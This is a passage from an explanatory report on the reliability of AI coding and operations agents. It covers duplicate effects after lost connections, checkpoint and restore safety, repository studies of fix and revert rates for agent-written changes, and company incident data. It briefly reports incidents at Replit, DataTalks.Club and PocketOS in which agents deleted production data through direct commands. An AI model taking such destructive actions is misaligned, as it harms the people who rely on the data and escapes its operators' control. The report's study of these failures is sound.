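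The usual protection is an idempotency key, a label that the program sends with a request. If the payment company receives a second request with the same key, it returns the first result and moves no more money. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that an ordinary program resends the same request, but a model writes it again and may word it differently. If the program computes the key from the text, "Refund for order 812" and "Refund, order 812" get different keys, and the customer is refunded twice, for a total of $80. Two intended refunds of $20 to the same customer could also have identical text and so get the same key, and the payment company would ignore the second.

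*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often effects repeat when an agent loses contact with a service. This differs from a restore, but in both cases the agent doesn't know whether the action already happened. The study ran 12 tasks, such as renewing a subscription or changing a database's structure, with and without a fault that cut the connection after the service had made the change but before it confirmed it.

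Two small open models completed 83.5 percent of the tasks without the fault. With it, they correctly completed 46.7 percent of the tasks they could do. Simple retries caused a duplicate effect in 53.3 percent of their runs, and in 58.4 percent of runs with two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. The retries followed a fixed rule, so these duplicate rates reflect the rule more than the models' judgement.

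Keys helped only where the service supported them. With the commercial models, correct recovery rose only from 21.5 percent with plain retries to 33.2 percent with keys, because most of the test services did not support keys. It rose to 97.2 percent once Sah and colleagues added support to the services in all 12 tasks. A team would therefore do better to check which of its services support keys than to look for a model that recovers better.

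The timing of the fault matters as well. On four tasks with several steps, the commercial models recovered correctly at these rates:

| When the connection failed | Plain retry | With keys | Check first, then retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through it | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| After it, before confirmation | 43% | 46% | 75% |

A fault partway through a task is the hardest to recover from because it leaves the service between its old state and its new one. In one task, Git had left a lock file that blocked every further attempt. The agent recovered only one of the four tasks by checking first. That task was the deployment of a cloud service, where the agent could see what already existed and had a way to continue.

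### What a safe restore has to remember

*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, August 2026) treats the problem mathematically. In its example, an agent is buying one laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint, gets the purchase approved and authorises payment to supplier R. It then restores the checkpoint to look at supplier L. A system that checks only the restored files may ask for approval again or buy a second laptop from L.

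The proposed solution puts a trusted program between the agent and its tools, with a record that the agent can't change. Before a restore takes effect, the program works out every way the task could still finish within the rules, then removes any that could make a required result impossible to reach later. The agent may follow only the ways that remain. If none remain, the program refuses the restore and returns a proof that no safe way exists. The same method covers forks, which split the work into alternatives, and merges, which join them again.

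Zheng and colleagues prove that this check permits every safe restore and no unsafe ones. They also prove that a complete list of past calls and authorisations isn't enough to decide whether a restore is safe. The record must also show which calls refer to the same real action. Without that link, the program can't determine whether a restored request to "approve purchase 42" repeats the old approval or needs a new one. As in the refund problem, a key computed from the text can't reliably provide this link.

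The proofs make three strong assumptions: every tool call goes through the trusted program, someone has written down the rules and the required results, and the program knows which action each call refers to. PocketOS's agent sent its request directly to Railway. For the proofs to cover that request, the trusted program would have had to recognise a volume deletion inside a shell command, or the agent would have needed an environment where it could reach Railway only through the trusted program.

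The guarantee also covers only permission. It prevents a second authorisation, but it can't take back a payment already sent or show that the payment arrived. Zheng and colleagues checked the core of the method in the proof assistant Lean and ran 19 tests of their program, but they did not try it on a company's real purchases.

### From benchmarks to live systems

Researchers who study agents have paid little attention to recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, June 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. It calls rollback "the rarest capability" and found that research concentrates more on storing and retrieving information than on governing or recovering it. The survey describes its collection as a map of the field, not a full count. It mostly covers agents' memory, so rollback is probably more common among coding tools.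 *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (November 2026), a review of research on cloud systems, found only one study with production evidence for agent applications. The rest of the evidence came mainly from code repositories and test systems.

Test systems leave out other users. AgentRewind's agent has its folder to itself, so going back an hour erases only its own work, but doing the same in the shop's database would also erase an hour of orders. UndoBench simulates Stripe and Amazon's cloud on a local machine and causes one fault per run, while in a real outage several things tend to fail together. Sah and colleagues left out snapshots because nobody can take a snapshot of a payment company's systems, and sagas because the tools came without registered compensations. They also didn't test faults during the undo.

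The larger difference may be in noticing that something is wrong, which an agent must do before it asks for a checkpoint. In Zhuang and colleagues' tests, a program reports after each submission which requirement the agent has missed. A live system has alarms for only some faults. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents work together. In 72 percent of the runs, the agents received evidence of their mistake before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it.

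Wang and colleagues also had an AI model judge whether restoring the agent's own state to just before the mistake would have been enough. The model judged that it would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, it judged that the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. Nearly all the runs were attempts to answer research questions, so the proportions may not hold for agents that change software. But they fit the result that AgentRewind without its note did worse than no rewinding.

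A team can cheaply test the undo behavior that matters most to it. To check for duplicate refunds, for example, it can give its agent a copy of the system and a payment provider's test account, cut the connection just after a refund, restore the agent to an earlier checkpoint, and count the refunds.

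## How often agent-written changes fail and how long recovery takes

The incidents at Replit, DataTalks.Club, PocketOS and Amazon became public because something went wrong, so they can't show how often agents' changes fail. Researchers have tried to measure this in public code repositories, where anyone can follow a change after it's merged. Companies know more about failures in their own live systems, but they rarely publish the numbers, and most don't separate agents' changes from people's.

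### Follow-up fixes

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by five coding agents and 5,044 by people, all from GitHub projects with at least 500 stars. They first collected possible fixes, which were later pull requests with a "fix" label that were merged within 30 days and changed at least one of the same files, ignoring files such as changelogs that nearly every pull request changes. An AI model then judged whether each possible fix corrected the earlier change. In a sample that one of the researchers rechecked, 54 of the 60 fixes the model had identified were real.

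Over the period for which both groups have data, verified fixes followed 3.68 percent of agents' pull requests (74 of 2,012) and 2.34 percent of people's (95 of 4,063). Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95 percent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39), so the true odds could be only slightly higher or more than double. The comparison doesn't adjust for the size of pull requests, which could explain part of the difference or hide some of it. Studies of similar data disagree on whether agents' pull requests are typically larger or smaller than people's.

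The search for fixes may exaggerate the difference because it covered only pull requests in AIDev, a public dataset with 932,791 pull requests by agents but only 6,618 by people. The human pull requests average about eight per project over six months, so many fixes by people must be missing. People wrote 89 percent of the fixes to people's changes but only 27 percent of the fixes to agents' changes, so the missing fixes lower the human rate more than the agent rate. If AIDev contained half of the human fixes in these projects, the corrected rates would be roughly 4.7 percent for agents and 4.4 percent for people, but the true share could be higher or lower.

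### Reverts

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, looked for reverts after 26,283 merged pull requests. For each one, Kraishan took the file it had changed most and searched that file's commit messages over the next 90 days for signs of a revert. These appeared after 11.5 percent of people's pull requests, 6.1 percent of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5 percent of those by Devin. The other three agents did not differ clearly from people.

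All of these rates are probably too high. As Kraishan describes the method, the revert doesn't have to undo the pull request itself, so a pull request that touches a busy file can be counted as reverted when someone reverts an unrelated change. An 11.5 percent revert rate is hard to reconcile with a verified-fix rate of 2.34 percent for people's changes, even allowing for the longer window and the missing fixes.

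The low rate for Codex also needs careful interpretation, because Codex may simply have worked in projects where people revert less. Kraishan took the human pull requests from 810 projects that also had agents' pull requests, but the agents' figures include about 2,000 other projects with no human comparison. At least 8,000 of the 17,756 Codex pull requests come from those other projects.

### How long lines of code last

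Two studies followed individual lines of code until someone changed or deleted them. Both report hazard ratios, which here compare how quickly this happens to agents' lines and to people's. A ratio of 1 means the rates are the same, and a ratio of 0.5 means an agent's line is half as likely to be changed or deleted at any given moment as a person's line of the same age.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects until the end of 2025. The hazard ratio was 0.83 with pull requests weighted equally, so agents' lines lasted somewhat longer than human-written ones. With lines weighted equally, it was 0.91, and the interval of 0.69 to 1.20 is compatible with no difference.

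The researchers use 100 invented pull requests to show why the weighting matters. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later. The other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody changes. The share of code that changed is 91 percent when counted by line, but only 1 percent of the pull requests were affected.

Developers also change lines that have no bugs, so Rahman and colleagues sorted the later commits by purpose. Bug fixes made up 35.6 percent of the commits that changed agent-written lines and 32.5 percent of those that changed human-written lines.

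In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) studied 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. They also found no clear difference in how soon agents' and people's lines changed overall, but they found a larger difference in fixes and reverts. Bug fixes, security fixes and reverts together changed agents' lines at 1.49 times the rate for people's lines, with an interval from 1.05 to 2.12. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0 percent of agents' lines and 2.7 percent of people's. For reverts alone, the interval runs from 0.57 to 3.54, which is too wide to show whether agents' lines are reverted at a higher or lower rate.

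Nobody has tested why the two studies disagree. Xia and Miller count each line separately, so a few very large commits could strongly influence their results. The difference could also come from the newer agents in their data. Sorting commits by their messages is also error-prone. Rahman and colleagues found that a careless search for "auth", meant to find security work, also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add. This raised the apparent share of security and testing work on agents' code from 3.9 to 29.7 percent.

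The results for individual agents show how much depends on the measure:

| Agent | Verified fix within 30 days | Apparent revert within 90 days | Hazard ratio for any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 5.5% | 6.1% | 0.69 |
| GitHub Copilot | 3.5% | 12.5% | 0.75 |
| Devin | 3.7% | 14.5% | 0.96 |
| Cursor | 5.2% | 11.4% | 1.81 |
| Claude Code | 3.2% | 10.5% | 1.66 |

Codex has the highest rate of verified fixes, but it also has the lowest revert rate, and its lines of code last the longest. The hazard ratios for Cursor and Claude Code come from only 44 and 31 pull requests, and Rahman and colleagues do not interpret them.

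Both studies that isolated fixes found more of them for agent-written changes, so the failure rate for these changes is probably moderately higher. But neither comparison group is purely agent or human work. Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents, and found that people had made some or all of the substantive changes in 28 percent of them. The human group probably includes undeclared AI work. This mixing tends to hide a real difference. Apart from Xia and Miller's, these studies also cover pull requests from before August 2025, when agents were much weaker than they are now.

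### Does review help?

Xia and Miller also tested whether six features of a project were associated with faster changes to agents' code. The clearest association was with the share of pull requests merged without review. For each additional ten percentage points in that share, the hazard ratio for agents' lines was about 6 percent higher. The ratio covers changes of every kind, including improvements, so this doesn't show that unreviewed agent code has more bugs. Together, the six features explained only 6 percent of the variation between projects.

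*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that people's pull requests lacked human review about as often as agents' pull requests in the same repositories. A person took part in reviewing about 30 percent of the agents' pull requests and 30.8 percent of the people's. About 71 percent of the agents' pull requests had some recorded review, but most of those were reviewed only by AI.

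A team that can't review every change could start with the pull requests that have the most commits. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that when one agent's pull request had ten times as many commits as another in the same project, its odds of needing a fix were about six times as high.

### Why a merged pull request may never reach production

In an open-source library, users get a merged change only after maintainers publish a release and the users install it, which may take months or never happen. A company may deploy a merged change but keep it switched off behind a feature flag. Many changes don't affect the running program. About a third of the merged pull requests that Rahman and colleagues traced changed no tracked source file, often because they changed only documentation. Thirty-six percent of the lines the researchers followed from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code were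 in test files.

Acceptance rates are an even less direct measure of how often changes fail in production. Watanabe and colleagues found that maintainers merged 83.8 percent of Claude Code's pull requests and 91.0 percent of those written by people. But maintainers often reject a sound change because it is too large or because someone else has already solved the problem.

Repository studies also miss failures that involve no pull request. Agents used direct commands to delete data at Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, so the figures above would not include those deletions.

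### Delivery data from companies

DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, measures AI use. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) draws on survey responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals. Harvey (2025), who leads DORA, sums up the result in *DORA 2025* by saying that AI improves throughput, "but often at the cost of stability". Harvey told TechTarget that the programme looks at how results change as respondents use more AI, and expresses the change in standard deviations.

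That makes DORA's evidence more relevant than a simple trend, but readers can't convert standard deviations into failures per hundred changes without the underlying data. The survey also describes respondents, not individual changes, so if teams that use more AI have more failures, the cause may be the AI-written changes or larger releases.

According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), DORA's May 2026 report on AI's return on investment describes a dip in productivity in the first one to three months of adoption, before output climbs. A company that compares the month before adoption with the month after may therefore get a misleading result.

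CircleCI (2026), which runs automated builds and tests for other companies, reports that the success rate on main branches has fallen to 70.8 percent, the lowest in over five years. The typical team took 72 minutes to get back to a passing build, 13 percent longer than the year before. CircleCI uses these figures to support its claim that AI-generated code "breaks more often and takes longer to fix", but they cover all code, including code written by people, over a period in which AI use grew. They also measure builds rather than outages. A failed build often stops a faulty change before it reaches users, so a low success rate can mean that the tests are catching more faults.

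Faros AI's 2026 report covers two years of activity by 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. According to the newsletter article *The metrics your manager is watching while you ship PRs*, the report found that developers merged 16.2 percent more pull requests each while production quality declined. As presented in the newsletter, these results are also trends over time and don't separate agents' changes from people's.

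The average change failure rate can also stay the same while some organisations improve and others get worse. DX, another vendor of engineering data, reports that many organisations' rates now swing by three percentage points in either direction. The industry benchmark is 4 percent, so some could be near 1 percent and others near 7.

The observability company Honeycomb gives the most detailed figures for a single production system. In Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, AI contributed to at least 82.6 percent of new lines by June 2026, and the number of pull requests had risen to about 2.5 times its earlier level:

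| Period | Incidents per quarter | Compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 average | 18.5 | 1 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 32 | 1.7 times |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 53 | 2.9 times |

Incidents therefore grew more slowly than changes in one quarter and slightly faster in the next. Honeycomb concludes that incidents roughly follow the number of changes. If AI-assisted changes failed several times as often as the ones they replaced, incidents should have grown much faster. But Honeycomb was also hiring and investing in its platform, and it doesn't split the incidents by author. A split based on its commit labels would have been unreliable, since one of its heaviest Claude Code users had no AI-labelled commits.

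The size of releases can also distort failure rates. In the blog post *20 months on a platform for real-time quality analysis of video streams* (2026), a developer reports that the share of releases rolled back rose from about 8 to 17 percent after agents took over most of the coding, while releases grew from about two pull requests to ten. If pull requests fail independently and a single bad one causes a rollback, an 8 percent rollback rate means that about 4.1 percent of pull requests were bad. At that rate, 34 percent of the larger releases should have been rolled back. The actual 17 percent implies that only about 1.8 percent of pull requests were bad. The average pull request had apparently become safer even though releases failed twice as often, so smaller releases would probably have helped this project more than better code.

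### What leaders remember

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies that develop mission-critical software. The research firm Coleman Parkes conducted the survey in July and August 2026. Of the respondents, 81 percent said their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, commissioned the survey, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026).

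Undo benefits if companies believe that AI creates hard bugs, and it chose to survey the kind of company where bugs are hardest to find. The leaders also named causes from memory, often for incidents that other people had investigated. "Linked to" could mean anything from an agent's faulty change to a chatbot's bad advice, as in the dispute over Amazon's outages.

Even if every answer is correct, the 81 percent measures how many companies had at least one incident, not how often changes failed. If each company made 1,000 AI-assisted changes in those six months, and each change had a one in 600 chance of causing an incident, about 81 percent of the companies would have had at least one. A company making ten times as many changes at the same rate would almost certainly have had one. The survey can't show whether AI makes failure more likely without the number of changes and the same question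 about changes that people wrote unaided.

According to Stokel-Walker, 93 percent of the leaders also said that an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of a problem's cause. A wrong diagnosis can lengthen an outage whether a person or an AI wrote the faulty code, but the figure doesn't show how often this happens or how much time it adds to recovery.

### How the measures combine

The failure rate is only one part of what users experience. A simple estimate of downtime is:

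weekly downtime = changes per week × share that fail × average recovery time

The figures in this table are invented:

| Situation | Changes | Share that fail | Recovery time | Weekly downtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 100 | 5% | 1 hour | 5 hours |
| Twice as many changes | 200 | 5% | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Failures and recovery slightly worse as well | 200 | 6% | 1.2 hours | 14.4 hours |
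| The same failures, but faster recovery | 200 | 6% | 25 minutes | 5 hours |

In the third row, downtime nearly triples, although changes only double and the other two measures are each a fifth worse. Most of the increase comes from the number of changes. A company whose agents are as reliable as its engineers could still have twice the downtime if it ships twice as many changes and doesn't recover faster. Spotify seems to have prepared for this. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) lists rollback capacity among the things the company changed as its volume of merged code grew.

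The formula assumes that failures don't overlap and that each one takes down the whole service. A fault that affects 1 percent of customers should count for much less.

The average recovery time can also mislead. Of the 12 weekly failures in the third row, 11 might last six minutes each because automatic rollback ends them, while the twelfth lasts 13.3 hours because it damaged the database. The average would still be 1.2 hours. Making rollback twice as fast would save this company 33 minutes a week, while halving the database recovery time would save more than six and a half hours.

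### Do agents' failures take longer to repair?

None of the sources above compares recovery time after agent-written and human-written changes in production. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues come closest. In both of their groups, half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week. But they measured the time from merge to fix, and most of that time may have passed before anyone noticed a problem. CircleCI measured the time to a passing build and did not break it down by author.

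Recovery could be slower or faster when an agent wrote the faulty change. There may be nobody who understands the agent's code well enough to repair it quickly, but agents can also search logs and write a repair within minutes. In Honeycomb's experience, AI has sometimes found the cause quickly and sometimes led engineers to pursue a confident wrong answer. How a company deploys may affect recovery time more than either of these factors. Honeycomb says it recovers "within the hour" because its next scheduled deployment is always soon, and that applies to faulty changes by people and agents alike.

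A useful study would need the following records from live systems:

- **Every deployed change**, including direct commands and changes to settings, with a reliable record of whether an agent or a person wrote it.
- **Separate times** for the start of the failure, its detection, the return of service and the repair of any damaged data. PocketOS had a working database again within a day or so, but its recent bookings were missing for about three days.
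- **The method of recovery**, and whether a person or an agent carried it out. Otherwise a company that writes code with agents and also repairs it with them can't tell which of the two affected the recovery time.
- **The kind of change and the service it affected**, since a mistake on a help page is easier to repair than a faulty migration.

Ideally, a company would assign similar tasks at random to agents and people, because engineers otherwise choose which work to give an agent. It would also need about 8,000 changes from each group to distinguish a failure rate of 5 percent from one of 6 percent by the usual statistical standards. A company with 200 changes a week, half of them by agents, would need a year and a half to collect that many, and by then it would probably be using different agents.
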